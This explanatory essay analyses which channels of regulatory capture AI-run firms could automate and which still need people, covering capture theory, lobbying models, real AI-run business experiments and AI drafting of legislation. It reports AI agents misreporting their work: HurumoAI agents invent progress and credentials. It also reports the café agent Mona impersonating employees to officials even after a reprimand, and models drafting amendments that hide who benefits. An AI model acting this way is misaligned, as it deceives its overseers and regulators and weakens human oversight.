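# Which Channels of Regulatory Capture AI-Run Firms Could Automate, and Which Need People

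## Regulatory capture and the AI-run firm

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers the wording or enforcement of its regulations away from the public interest and toward its own. Most of the methods are legal and familiar. Firms draft text for legislators, comment on proposed rules, pay for research, sue agencies, give money to campaigns and hire former officials. Economists, lawyers and political scientists have studied these methods for more than fifty years. Most of their evidence comes from the United States, and nearly all of it concerns firms made up of people.

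By 2026 a few experimenters had put AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that can send e-mail, place orders and spend money, in charge of small businesses. Such a business would have the usual reasons to care about the rules that bind it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) warns of a loop in which companies replace human workers with AI, use their growing economic power to shape policy and public opinion, and gain still more economic power as a result. The loop requires companies to turn wealth into favorable rules, and some ways of doing that may still need a person.

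### What counts as capture

The modern theory of regulatory capture dates from 1971, when the Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries, as a rule, acquire their regulation and shape it mainly for their own benefit. He never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, but readers have associated it with him ever since.

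Stigler began with the state's power to coerce, which no private company has. An industry can seek four things from the state: cash subsidies, barriers against new competitors, curbs on substitutes (butter producers would like to suppress margarine) and state-enforced prices. He thought industries usually preferred barriers to cash. By his figures, oil import quotas cost American consumers at least $5 billion a year. Half that sum in cash would have pleased the industry equally well, but existing refiners would have had to share it with every newcomer.

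In Stigler's account, voters put up with this because each such policy costs any one of them little, and learning about it takes time and effort. The industry, however, has a large stake. A representative who turns down ten big industries can expect all ten to help elect a more obliging successor. So the industry goes to a political party and offers "the two things a party needs: votes and resources."

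Stigler's best-known test concerned truck weight limits. In the early 1930s the railroads wanted states to set these limits low because trucks were taking their freight. Stigler found higher limits in states where farmers owned more trucks, where the average rail haul was longer (so that trucks threatened the railroads less) and where a larger share of highways had a good surface. The three factors accounted for about half of the variation among states in the limit for four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The pattern fits capture, but some of it also fits legislatures that were protecting their roads. Concern about road damage cannot explain the rule in Texas and Louisiana, which allowed a truck 7,000 pounds of payload if it served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroad, but 14,000 pounds if it served only one.

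Fifty years after Stigler's article, a critic writing in ProMarket listed overclaiming first among its five core weaknesses and gave its most famous line, about industries acquiring regulation, as the main example. Stigler also told scholars to deduce a law's true purpose from its effects. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss reply that almost any rule moves money from one party to another, so a search for winners always finds some. They define capture as a consistent or repeated shift of regulation, "in law or application", away from the public interest and toward the industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself."

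Capture is hard to prove under that definition. Anyone alleging it should first say what the public interest was, specifically enough that others could show them to be wrong. They should then show that policy moved away from that interest toward the industry's, that the industry intended this, and that it did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the shift. Evidence of motive alone is not enough. Carpenter and Moss give the example of Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who in 1892 advised a railroad president to leave the new Interstate Commerce Commission alone because it would come to share the railroads' view as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter for decades as proof of capture, but it shows only that one man with a stake in the outcome predicted it. Stigler reported that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not let in a single new trunk airline since 1938, but Carpenter and Moss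 consider even that case not fully proven, because there is little evidence of the airlines' intent and action.

Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, the public still does better with the regulation than without it, while under strong capture it would gain if the government scrapped the regulation or replaced it entirely. Stigler worried about industries that obtain rules to keep rivals out, but much of the recent alarm concerns what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which firms get rules loosened or enforcement relaxed.

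Capture is hard to identify because nobody can measure the public interest directly. In an essay for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests inferring it from the statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld, so that capture means a departure from what the statute intended. This works tolerably well for agencies but badly for Congress, because when an industry gets what it wants in the statute itself, there is no departure to detect.

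Lobbying, the attempt to persuade officials, is distinct from capture, and the US Constitution protects it as a form of petition. If a chemical maker shows an agency that the agency's proposed test gives false readings, it has lobbied, and the rule is better for it. The same company might file a similar-looking document to delay a limit it knows is sound, but one delay would not be capture, which takes a repeated shift. A capture channel is any route by which a firm influences the people or texts that regulate it, and honest and dishonest firms use the same channels. So if we know that an AI-run firm could operate a channel, we know something about its means but much less about whether it would capture a regulator.

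### How a US statute and a US rule are made

A statute starts as a bill that a member of the House or the Senate introduces, and that normally goes to a committee. Most bills go no further. The committee can hold hearings and rewrite the text before it votes to send the bill to the full chamber. Both chambers must then pass the same text, and they settle any differences by trading amendments or appointing a joint committee. In the Senate, a minority can hold up most bills by filibuster, which means refusing to let debate end, and it takes 60 of the 100 senators to overcome this. The president signs the bill or vetoes it, and two thirds of each chamber can override a veto. A firm can try to influence the process at any of these points, including through the staff who draft the bill, the member who offers an amendment, and the chair who decides whether the bill moves. Stopping a bill is easier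 than passing one, because a single blocked step is enough. Carpenter and Moss caution that an industry-friendly law that survives for decades may owe its long life to these obstacles, so its survival alone proves nothing about capture.

Statutes leave much of the detail to agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency, which fill it in by writing rules that have the force of law. Agencies usually do this through notice and comment, a procedure set out in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The agency publishes a proposed rule, and anyone may comment on it within a set period, often 30 to 60 days. The agency must consider the comments, answer the significant ones and explain its reasons when it publishes the final rule. A White House office also reviews the more important rules, usually both before the proposal and before the final version. A party that the final rule injures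 can sue, and a court can strike the rule down if the agency exceeded its powers, skipped a required step or acted in a way that was "arbitrary" or "capricious", which often means that it failed to deal with a serious objection. A substantive comment, meaning one with evidence or legal argument that the agency must answer or risk losing in court, can therefore support a later lawsuit.

Regulators do much of their work outside that procedure. Before the proposal, officials collect data from firms and meet with them. Afterward they issue guidance, grant permits, inspect plants and decide which violations to pursue, mostly without asking for public comment. Corrosive capture can occur in any of these activities without changing the text of the rule.

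### Degrees of AI-run firm

An AI-run firm is a legal business entity in which AI systems make the operating decisions, with few or no human employees. Many companies that use AI heavily do not qualify. At the lowest degree of automation, software assists staff and a person still decides. The Swedish business site Dagens PS describes one example, Mark Zuckerberg's project to train an agent to help him with his work as chief executive of Meta.

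At the next level up, agents run a department or a function. Dagens PS also describes a system Amazon tested in its warehouses that reassigned workers among tasks every three minutes. Several warehouse managers asked engineers to switch it off, saying it ignored what individual workers were good at. Amazon says the complaints came from a few managers early in the test.

In the most fully AI-run firms, agents make the operating decisions across the whole business, including prices, suppliers, hiring and marketing. People may still own these firms and set their goals. The decisions that take effect before a human sees them are a better guide to how far AI runs a firm than people's job titles are.

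### How far practice has come

Evan Ratliff, an American journalist, founded a startup called HurumoAI to find out what agents could do. *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes a staff in which an agent named Kyle served as co-chief executive with Ratliff, other agents headed technology, sales and human resources, and one human intern reported to an agent. Within three months they had a working prototype of an app. But the agents also made things up. The technology chief gave a detailed report of a 40% gain in mobile performance when no development work had taken place, and Kyle falsely claimed a Stanford degree and a seven-figure investment. Ratliff estimated that the agents invented about a tenth of what they told him, and these inventions stayed in their memory as fact. The agents rarely kept working unless he prompted them, so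 HurumoAI sits somewhere below the highest degree, despite its organization chart. As of May 2026 it had no revenue, and Kyle's pitches to investors had been unsuccessful.

LinkedIn, meanwhile, banned the agents' profiles under its policy against bots. Kyle's lasted longest and gathered more than 300 connections before it went too.

In mid-April 2026, Andon Labs, an AI safety startup in San Francisco, opened a café in Stockholm and put an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini model, in charge of nearly everything except making the coffee. According to Republic World's *Human Barista, AI Boss?*, Mona arranged electricity and internet, secured permits for food handling and outdoor seating, advertised for baristas and opened accounts with wholesalers. By May the café had taken in a little over $5,700, and less than $5,000 remained of a budget of more than $21,000, though one-time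 setup costs explain much of the spending. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) lists mistaken orders of 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Andon Labs said Mona forgot old orders because the model can hold only a limited amount of text at once. Six months on, business was no better. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

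Mona, the AI running a café in Stockholm, could not use BankID, the digital identity system that most business in Sweden requires. tportal's *Kafićem u Stockholmu upravlja AI*, a Croatian news report, describes what followed. Mona picked suppliers that did not ask for BankID, and signed a three-year electricity contract without comparing prices. Company registration and tax filings could not be done without BankID, so Mona had to ask people for help. When the café applied for an alcohol license, Mona e-mailed the authorities under the names of Andon Labs employees, reasoning that officials would take a request more seriously if it came from a real person. After a reprimand, Mona promised to stop, but soon sent another message under a different colleague's name.

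In July 2026, Skyfall AI announced a plan to buy a small software or online retail business for up to $1 million, install an AI chief executive and double the revenue within six months. People would keep only the legal and regulatory duties, which PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026) lists as signing the acquisition documents, setting up banking and filing taxes.

By November, Skyfall AI had bought three businesses. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reports that monthly revenue at one had grown by 127.7%, that a second was still 3% below its level at purchase, and that the third was too new to judge. These are the company's own figures. Skyfall's release describes the second business as having "stabilized" after five years of decline. It also says that the AI had been running the first two for "over two months", so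 the AI may not have been in charge for part of the quarter in which the first business's revenue more than doubled. One good result out of two over so short a time is encouraging for Skyfall, but it is not much evidence about AI-run firms in general.

The release is more useful on control. Before an agent acts, a separate program checks the proposed action against the owner's rules, then allows it, allows it and notifies the owner, requires approval, or blocks it. An owner might allow automatic refunds of up to $30 and require approval for larger ones. So although Skyfall advertises businesses that run autonomously, a human owner still makes the most important decisions. A firm could apply the same kind of rules to its dealings with government, for example by letting agents file routine comments but requiring a person to approve every lawsuit.

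The system also stores the matching rule with each decision, which is relevant to the proof of intent that Carpenter and Moss ask for. Investigators of an ordinary company hope to find a candid memo, whereas an AI-run firm might have a written reason for every step it took. Those records would help prove intent if a court could obtain them and if the recorded reasons were the real ones. HurumoAI's invented progress report is a reason to doubt the second condition. Whether or not software can push a rule "knowingly", an owner who sets its goals certainly can.

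### Analysis and trust

Surplus gloves and nonexistent app improvements are failures of competence, which is what has improved fastest from one generation of models to the next. But a more capable Mona still could not get a BankID, because BankID identifies people.

Some channels of influence require mainly cognitive labor, such as reading, analysis, drafting and argument. Comments on proposed rules and draft amendments are mostly this kind of work, and an AI-run firm can produce both in abundance for the price of computing. Other channels depend on relationship capital, the access and trust that a particular person has earned with particular officials. Whether a committee chair returns a phone call, for example, depends on who is calling. Most channels also need money or legal standing, and the law requires a human being at certain steps. Stigler drew a partly similar distinction when he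 wrote that an industry seeking regulation must offer a political party votes and resources. A firm without employees may have ample resources, but it has no staff to vote and nobody to chair a fund-raising committee, which was his example of a contributed service.

Sam Pasupalak, Skyfall's chief executive, acknowledges in BetaKit's *They helped pioneer deep learning in Canada* (2026) that the company's models cannot replicate the management of human relationships. Dagens PS quotes his co-founder, Kaheer Suleman, as saying that trust still matters and that people should always remain accountable to some extent. An AI-run firm could hire someone with connections to officials, much as the café hired baristas. It is less clear what such a person would cost, who would take the job, and how far officials would trust someone who speaks for a business that no person runs. Cheap analysis might lower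 the price of hiring well-connected people, because officials could get expertise anywhere, or raise it, because officials would no longer know whose expertise to believe.

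## What each channel of influence requires

Two research teams have tried to list the ways the AI industry influences its regulators. Both studied companies run by people. Tobacco, drug and oil companies used many of the same methods long before AI companies did.

### Two lists of channels

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. Agenda-setting, or steering officials toward some problems and away from others, came up in 15 interviews. Advocacy, which includes private meetings, dinners and panels, came up in 13. Academic capture, where industry money shapes research, came up in ten, and information management, where companies withhold facts or release only flattering ones, came up in nine. Media capture and cultural capture through status, where officials defer to people with technical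 or social prestige, came up in seven each.

These counts show which channels the experts were thinking of. The interviewer showed them a table of mechanisms before asking which ones mattered, and this may have prompted some answers. The team recruited through professional lists and referrals, excluded anyone working for a developer of general-purpose AI, and spoke to only two people from congressional staffs. Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured US AI policy. They also named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so they would have struggled to agree on the public interest that a captured policy departs from. Only one expert mentioned information overload, which means sending officials more material than they can assess. Cheap text probably helps that channel more than any other, but in early 2024 few companies had AI agents that could exploit it.

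Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, worked from news articles instead. They sorted the industry's methods into 27 mechanisms under five headings and found 249 cases of them in 100 articles. They drew 25 of the articles from a collection compiled by their own experts and 75 from Reuters coverage of the EU AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first set and 3% of the second. The revolving door, the movement of people between government posts and industry jobs, appeared in 24% and 5%. These gaps probably reflect how the team chose the articles more than how much lobbying took place.

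The labels also required considerable judgment. Two people read each article separately, and before they compared notes they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same for 44 and none of the same for 35. Ignoring existing laws and misinterpreting them were among the most common labels. Carpenter and Moss use "capture" to mean steering the regulation itself, and a company that breaks a privacy law has not done that, though it may show that enforcement is weak. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs or what it changes. News coverage would be a poor guide to either, because private influence, such as a dinner that changes a senator's mind, is seldom reported.

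### A test of inputs

Neither list sorts the channels by what they require. The "advocacy" category, for example, includes both briefings, which an AI-run firm could prepare, and dinners, which it could not attend. To find out what such a firm could do alone, we need to identify what each channel requires.

An AI-run firm has plenty of cognitive labor and can earn money like any other business. Some channels also require a legal person with the right to act. A company is a legal person, so it can sign contracts and sue in its own name even though the software that runs it cannot. Other channels require a human whom an official trusts, and a firm without employees has to hire or borrow one.

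Some laws also require a human at a particular step, regardless of trust. A signature requirement may be easy to meet, because the signer need not know anyone in government. Mona's café, for example, needed someone with a BankID, whether or not Swedish officials had heard of them. A firm that needs someone whose call a committee chair will take has far fewer people to choose from.

Government offices can also handle only so much work. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026) argues that AI agents could increase the number and complexity of requests to government, because they make requests easier to submit and more likely to succeed. This is a prediction, but one office in Congress already shows signs of strain. According to Moon (2026), *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol*, Politico reported in August 2026 that error-filled AI-written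 bills were swamping the House Office of Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn members' ideas into legal text. According to The Insider's Russian-language summary of the same reporting, *Сотрудники Конгресса США массово пишут законопроекты через ChatGPT и Claude*, 61 lawyers and 19 support staff prepared more than 30,000 drafts in the last Congress. In the first 60 days of the current one, the office received 5,623 requests, 72% more than two years earlier. AI may account for only part of that rise. But the head of the office told a House subcommittee that text from outside authors, human or computer, takes his staff considerably longer to check and correct. So a firm that sends a finished draft may save itself work but create more for the office.

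### Three theories of what a lobbyist supplies

How much of lobbying AI could take over depends on what lobbyists actually provide. Scholars have three main answers.

Stigler described industries bringing votes and resources to a political party. His account belongs to the exchange theory, in which a group gives campaign money and a legislator gives support in return. If this is right, AI changes little, because an AI-run firm's money works the same as any other firm's and its ability to produce analysis at low cost doesn't matter. Neither side can sue the other for breaking such a deal. Some scholars think long relationships and reputation hold these deals together, which would put a new firm without people to represent it at a disadvantage. Others think groups pay a little before a vote and more afterward, and software could manage that schedule.

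Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, doubt that trading contributions for votes explains most lobbying. They cite a careful study of farm groups' political action committees (PACs), which collect money and give it to candidates. By its estimates, these committees won votes by raising their contributions by only $180 during debate on the 1985 farm bill and $130 during debate on the 1990 one. Those are very low prices for a legislator's vote. PACs also give most to legislators who already agree with them, which makes little sense if the aim is to buy votes.

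In the persuasion theory, a lobbyist can change a legislator's mind with private information about how voters in a district see an issue or what a policy would do. Since the lobbyist gains by shading the truth, the information has influence only to the extent that the legislator believes it. AI would make the information cheaper to gather, but an AI-run firm would still need someone the legislator believed. It is unclear, however, why legislators who are about to vote would need the long reports that lobbyists send them, since they already hear from colleagues, party leaders, committee staff and the White House.

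Hall and Deardorff propose that lobbying is mainly a legislative subsidy, in which lobbyists give free work to legislators who already agree with them. In their model, a legislator's office has limited effort to divide between one issue and all the others. Lobbying increases what the office can do without changing the legislator's preferences.

The effect of a lobbyist's help depends on its form. Suppose an office has 100 hours a month and always spends a tenth of its time on product safety. If a lobbyist's work frees up ten hours that the office can use for anything, it will spend 11 hours on product safety instead of ten, and the other nine hours will go elsewhere. An office that spends 60% of its time on the issue would put six of the ten hours into it, which is one reason to help the keenest allies first. Now suppose the lobbyist instead adds an hour of work for every hour the office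 spends on product safety. Even if the first office still spends only ten hours on the issue, product safety now gets 20 hours of work. Hall and Deardorff think real lobbying is closer to this second case, which they call a matching grant. The office has to contribute staff time, contacts, standing with colleagues and its right to take part in the legislative process, none of which a lobbyist can supply.

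The theory explains why lobbyists spend so much time with legislators who already agree with them, and why think tanks with no campaign money to give still get meetings. But scholars knew of both patterns before Hall and Deardorff built the model to fit them, so they are weak tests of it. Contact with allies can also involve some persuasion, because a lobbyist can equip an ally to win over undecided colleagues. Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to try to change a legislator's own position only when that legislator has weak views, a public vote is coming and the result is in doubt.

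Of the three theories, subsidy leaves the most room for automation, because much of the help lobbyists give legislators is analysis and drafting. But lobbyists also supply political intelligence, such as who is wavering and what would satisfy them, and much of that comes from talking to people. Some congressional staff also already ask chatbots for drafts, according to The Insider. The more of this work an office can do itself, the less a firm's free labor is worth to it.

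Subsidy could also produce capture without corrupting anyone. Legislators would pursue goals they already held, but those whose goals suited well-funded groups would get more done. Cheap AI labor would cut the cost of this help for a tenants' association as well as for a bank. But if access and political intelligence stayed expensive, the bank would keep much of its advantage.

### One campaign, step by step

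A hypothetical AI-run firm sells electric space heaters online. A House committee is about to take up a safety bill that would give sellers six months to add a new cut-off switch, and the firm wants eighteen months.

The firm's agents can find the bill, get quotes from suppliers and work out that nobody can deliver enough switches in six months. This is nearly all cognitive work. If the finding is true, the committee ought to hear it, and telling the committee is ordinary lobbying.

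Next, the firm needs a legislator. Under Hall and Deardorff's theory, it should approach a member who already worries about burdens on small sellers, ideally one who leads the committee and so has a more professional staff and more control over its agenda. Agents could rank the members from voting records and public statements, but they would have more trouble learning that the chair had privately promised the bill's sponsor not to touch the deadline. Lobbyists often know about such promises because they deal with the same few people year after year.

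To be heard by an official's office, a firm needs a person the office trusts. One expert told Wei and colleagues that elected officials feel more or less obliged to meet lobbyists, because refusing looks like a snub. They probably would not feel the same obligation to software. No law stops a company from emailing a congressional office, but federal law requires firms to register paid lobbyists once their work passes certain thresholds. Hall and Deardorff hypothesize that a campaign contribution of a few hundred dollars might get a call returned by signaling a shared cause.

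The firm could also pay for someone else's contacts. In *Feeling the Elephant*, the Substack writer cainhillier describes a filing from late 2024 in which Microsoft reported paying a Washington lobbying firm $60,000 for the quarter. The three lobbyists were lawyers. One had worked for the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar, one for the Republican leader Mitch McConnell and one for the Justice Department. The filing groups artificial intelligence with cloud computing, privacy and other subjects, so it doesn't show what any single request cost. Economists have tried to estimate how much of such fees pays for connections. A trade association might be cheaper, since its staff already know the committee, but Wei and colleagues heard that larger companies may have more say in what associations ask for.

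Companies that build advanced AI still pay human lobbyists. Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, with some of the biggest increases coming from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). The watchdog group Public Citizen counted 3,570 federal lobbyists who worked on AI issues that year, 26% of all those registered, according to Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026). This suggests that these companies did not see their own models as a replacement for lobbyists, but the sums are small for them and they may simply be following custom.

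If the member likes the idea, the firm's agents can produce the amendment, a one-page explanation and a speech in minutes. A legislative assistant still has to set aside other work to read them, and the drafting lawyers have to check the text. Then the member has to ask colleagues for support, and they will want to know who is behind the request. An ordinary manufacturer could bring workers from a colleague's district to Washington. The heater firm has no workers, but it has customers. One expert told Wei and colleagues that AI companies might copy Uber, which has sent political appeals directly to its users. But the heater firm's customers may not want to write to Congress to support a later deadline for a safety switch.

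If the bill passes, an agency will probably have to write the details, and the firm could ask its ally in the legislature to intervene there as well. *What Happens After the Alarm?* (Hall and Miler, 2008) extends the subsidy theory to lobbyists who help legislators contest an agency's decisions. Agencies pay attention to these interventions partly because they take effort, which suggests the legislator may also be willing to start an investigation. If AI made letters to agencies almost effortless to write, agencies might take each one less seriously.

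Most steps in this campaign mix several inputs, and the scarcest one limits how many campaigns the firm can run. Suppose each campaign takes 100 hours of analysis and drafting, plus five hours from a lobbyist whose calls the staff return. If the lobbyist can spare the firm 50 hours a year, the firm can run ten campaigns a year. If AI makes the 100 hours free, the firm saves a lot of money but can still run only ten.

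Good analysis can sometimes stand in for a trusted person, though the calculation assumes it cannot. Hall and Deardorff point out that congressional offices regularly consult research groups that have no PAC and few members, largely because those groups have a reputation for accuracy. In such cases, the offices are at least partly trusting the organization rather than a particular person. An AI-run firm with a long record of accurate submissions might therefore need its lobbyist less, though officials would have to trust it on matters where it had money at stake.

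## Drafting bills, amendments and rules

To ask for a later deadline, the space-heater firm had to know that the bill existed, judge that it mattered, and estimate what it would do and whether it would pass. Then it had to write the change it wanted and take that change to an office likely to use it. Software companies now sell AI agents for most of these steps, and researchers have tested language models on several.

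### Finding the bills that matter

A company's government affairs team can face more than 79,000 bills in a single legislative session, according to Quorum (2026), a Washington firm that sells software to such teams. In July 2026 Quorum released an agent that reads the bills a client is tracking and uses the client's past positions to recommend a position and a priority for each, with reasons. A person then confirms or corrects each recommendation. According to YesPress' *Fed10* (2026), agents from Fed10, a five-person start-up, read every bill in Congress and the 50 states, sort them into threats and opportunities for a client, draft an amendment, and list whom to call and what to say. Quorum is describing its own product, the YesPress profile is admiring, and neither source gives an error rate. An AI-run firm could build a similar system without the human approval step.

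*Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (Nay 2023), an early experiment that does report error rates, tested whether a model could tell which bills mattered to which companies. John Nay, a researcher at Stanford's center for legal informatics, gave two OpenAI models of the GPT-3 generation the title, summary and subjects of a bill in Congress, along with a company's description of its business from its annual report. The model had to answer yes or no, explain its reasoning and state its confidence from 0 to 100.

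Nay tested the models on 485 pairs of bills and companies with known correct answers. Most of the bills were irrelevant to the company, so a program that always answered "no" would have scored 70.9%. The older model scored 52.2%. Its successor, which OpenAI released in November 2022, scored 75.1%, or about 20 more correct answers than always saying "no". The newer model gave a confidence above 90 on 433 of the 485 pairs but got only 79% of those right, so Nay's description of its confidence scores as relatively well calibrated seems generous.

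Nay wrote that AI could not do anywhere near the bulk of a lobbyist's job, and that the jump in performance between two successive models was the more significant finding. Both models are now obsolete, so their scores are weak evidence of what a firm could do today.

### Predicting effects and passage

*GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, September 2026) tests models on the next step, using 1,233 laws, bills and other policy documents, most of them in English and many from the United States. Models had to predict whether a measure would pass, which of 34 kinds of stakeholder it would affect, and whether it would help or harm each one.

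In the congressional records that the team used, only 14 of the 558 bills on AI had become law, so a forecaster who always predicted failure would almost always have been right. The team therefore used balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on measures that passed and on measures that failed, so always predicting failure scores 0.5. A model that saw only the bill scored 0.80, and one that also saw a dated list of earlier events scored 0.89. A forecast based only on the measure's jurisdiction scored 0.86, higher than the first model and only 0.03 below the second.

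Le and colleagues chose a GPT-3.5 model as their main forecaster because its training data ended in September 2021, so it could not have read how later bills turned out. A newer model might forecast better, or it might just remember the outcomes. For a cleaner test, the team recorded 68 forecasts for pending measures, which they plan to check after the current Congress adjourns on January 3, 2027.

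The models did worse at naming the stakeholders that a measure would affect. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed groups and false alarms, the best untrained approach scored 0.39 and a small model trained on past cases scored 0.62. An AI-run firm has an easier task, since it mainly needs to know how a bill would affect itself. Nay expected accuracy to rise sharply if models had more data about the company, and an AI-run firm's agents would already have its sales records and supplier contracts.

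### Writing amendments that few people notice

Nay also had the model write a letter to the sponsor of every bill it judged relevant, asking for changes. One sample letter, written in the name of the drugmaker Alkermes, was about a bill that would make Medicare negotiate drug prices. The model's first draft warmly supported the bill. Nay then told the model that the company wanted profits and disliked regulation, and that it should present its changes as motivated by broader reasons. The second draft called for Medicare to consider the costs of research, manufacturing and marketing when it negotiated, which would tend to support higher prices. The model argued for the company's interests only after Nay spelled them out. Carpenter and Moss ask for proof that an industry intended to shift policy, and an instruction like Nay's would be strong evidence.

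Later models wrote more useful text. Dogra, Pillutla and colleagues (2024), in *Deception in Reinforced Autonomous Agents*, extended Nay's data to about 4,500 pairs and had models draft amendments that would benefit a particular company. Ten people checked a sample from the strongest drafting model and found that about 90% of its first drafts would deliver the model's planned benefit, and that 83% of the planned benefits were substantial. The models could also make the beneficiary harder for other models to identify, but the team did not test this on human officials. The bills were short because the team left out any longer than 600 tokens, or roughly a page.

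The political scientist Amy McKay coined the term microlegislation for small changes in the law that serve a narrow interest, sometimes in ways few readers would expect. *How AI Could Write Our Laws*, a 2023 essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders in Schneier on Security, applies the term to AI. One of its examples is a 2013 Massachusetts bill to restrict the commercial use of data collected from schoolchildren online. Privacy advocates liked the bill, but it came from Microsoft's lobbyists, who wanted to keep Google Docs out of classrooms.

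The space-heater bill shows how small the change can be. Suppose it covers portable heaters rated at "1,500 watts or more". Many American heaters have a maximum rating of exactly 1,500 watts, because an ordinary household circuit cannot safely carry much more. An amendment changing the phrase to "more than 1,500 watts" would exempt all of those heaters. If the firm sells 36,000 of them a year and the new safety switch costs $4 each, the amendment would save it $144,000 every year. The twelve-month delay it first wanted would have saved that amount only once. A busy legislator might take the new wording for a tidier version of the old, but a safety group that compared it with a list of heaters on sale would see the effect immediately.

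Schneier and Sanders imagined an automated system that would do this in three parts. The first would generate possible changes and estimate whether a human reader would recognize them as substantive. The second would calculate what each change was worth to the client, and the third would plan how to win over legislators. They thought the second was the hardest because software would have to work out the financial effect of legal language. For the heater firm, that takes only a product list and multiplication. A legislator's office could run the same calculation to find out who gains from an amendment if it had the data and enough time before the vote, so Schneier and Sanders recommended narrower bills and longer gaps between an amendment and the vote on it.

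### Choosing whom to pitch

Once a firm has a draft, it has to decide which office to send it to. Le and colleagues simulated this step by having AI agents play governments, companies and other interests. Over several rounds, each agent chose whom to persuade or ally with and sent a message. Of the 4,254 pitches, 77% went to an agent that already held the same position, a pattern researchers call homophily.

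The result matches the theory of legislative subsidy, under which lobbyists mostly help their allies. But it is weak evidence about real lobbyists, because language models are trained on a great deal of writing about politics and may have reproduced this pattern from it. The share also differed between the two models, at 0.70 and 0.84.

Le and colleagues also simulated the October 2022 US controls on selling advanced chips to China. Ten agents exchanged 270 pitches, and none changed its position. In another exercise, where agents could propose deals, the agent playing American chipmakers offered the US government data and help with lobbying allied countries in return for legal protection and faster export licenses. The government agent would have tightened the rules if it had acted alone, but it committed to a more calibrated version instead. This single simulated deal is weak evidence that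 a firm may influence regulators more by offering something in return than by making a better argument.

The agents' histories came from public records such as votes, filings and lobbying disclosures, which poorly reflect private negotiations. For the same reason, the heater firm would miss the committee chair's promise about the deadline.

### Officials with the same tools

Legislators have long accepted text from outsiders. In 2013, the House passed a bill to repeal a rule in the Dodd-Frank financial reforms that kept banks from using deposits to trade in risky derivatives. The New York Times and Mother Jones found that language in the bill was nearly identical to what lobbyists had suggested (Michigan Public, 2013).

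Congressional staff can now get a draft from an AI model without calling a lobbyist, but the draft is often poor. Realtid's *"Skrämmande": Nu skriver AI amerikanska lagförslag, och de är fulla av fel*, a Swedish summary of Politico's reporting, gives examples from Wade Ballou, who headed the House's drafting office until 2024. He said models have trouble classifying money correctly under the law as a tax credit, a deduction, an exemption or a grant. A model that defines "state" as the 50 states could also exclude Washington, D.C., and Native American nations from a federal program. An outside draft that gets such details right would still reduce the office's work.

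Federal agencies have begun to draft rules with AI too. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with a version of Google's Gemini. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, told a meeting that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes. He wanted rules to go from idea to White House review in 30 days. According to notes of the meeting, he said, "We want good enough." A staff member said the department had already used AI to draft one aviation rule, which it had not yet published.

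At a demonstration for more than 100 employees, the presenter said that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing a regulation. He entered a few keywords on a topic from the audience, and Gemini produced what looked like a proposed rule. One employee recalled that it seemed to lack the binding text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations. The department had also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since President Trump returned to office, including more than 100 lawyers, so it would have fewer people to catch mistakes made by Gemini or by an industry.

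The law may not allow the department to delegate this much of the work. The lawyer Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, thinks there are reasonable but untested arguments that an agency falls short of its rulemaking duties if it only proofreads a model's output. If courts agreed, properly checking an AI draft might take as much human judgment as ordinary rulemaking, and a hasty rule would be easier to challenge.

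Even if officials can draft text for free, a firm could still offer them a draft that someone has checked, or facts that the agency cannot find elsewhere. It could also influence what officials ask a language model to write. Ascher notes that these models tend to reinforce the assumptions in their prompts. An official who asks Gemini for a rule "to reduce the burden of heater testing" has already accepted the industry's description of the problem, and the draft will probably build on it. A firm that got officials to describe the problem its way might not need to write any of the rule.

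One federal transit official told an AI conference that people would eventually just oversee "AI-to-AI interactions". Nay had warned in 2023 about AI shaping the law. He hoped that AI systems could learn from law what people value, because elected legislators write statutes and can lose their jobs if they misjudge the public. The Endangered Species Act, for instance, reflects a view of how people should treat the natural world. If AI systems start to shape the law, later systems that learn from it will be learning partly from earlier AI. Nay thought that many uncoordinated AI-written letters and drafts could gradually move policy away from what citizens want, even if no system had goals of its own. He concluded that AI should stop short of making law, though he left open where helping ends and lawmaking begins.

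Nay's argument depends on the law being a fairly good record of what citizens believe, which he says it largely is. Stigler would have disagreed, since he thought much regulation reflected what industries wanted. If Stigler was right, an AI system that learned its values from statutes would also absorb much of the influence of past lobbying, and AI lobbyists would worsen an existing problem.

### Who puts the text forward

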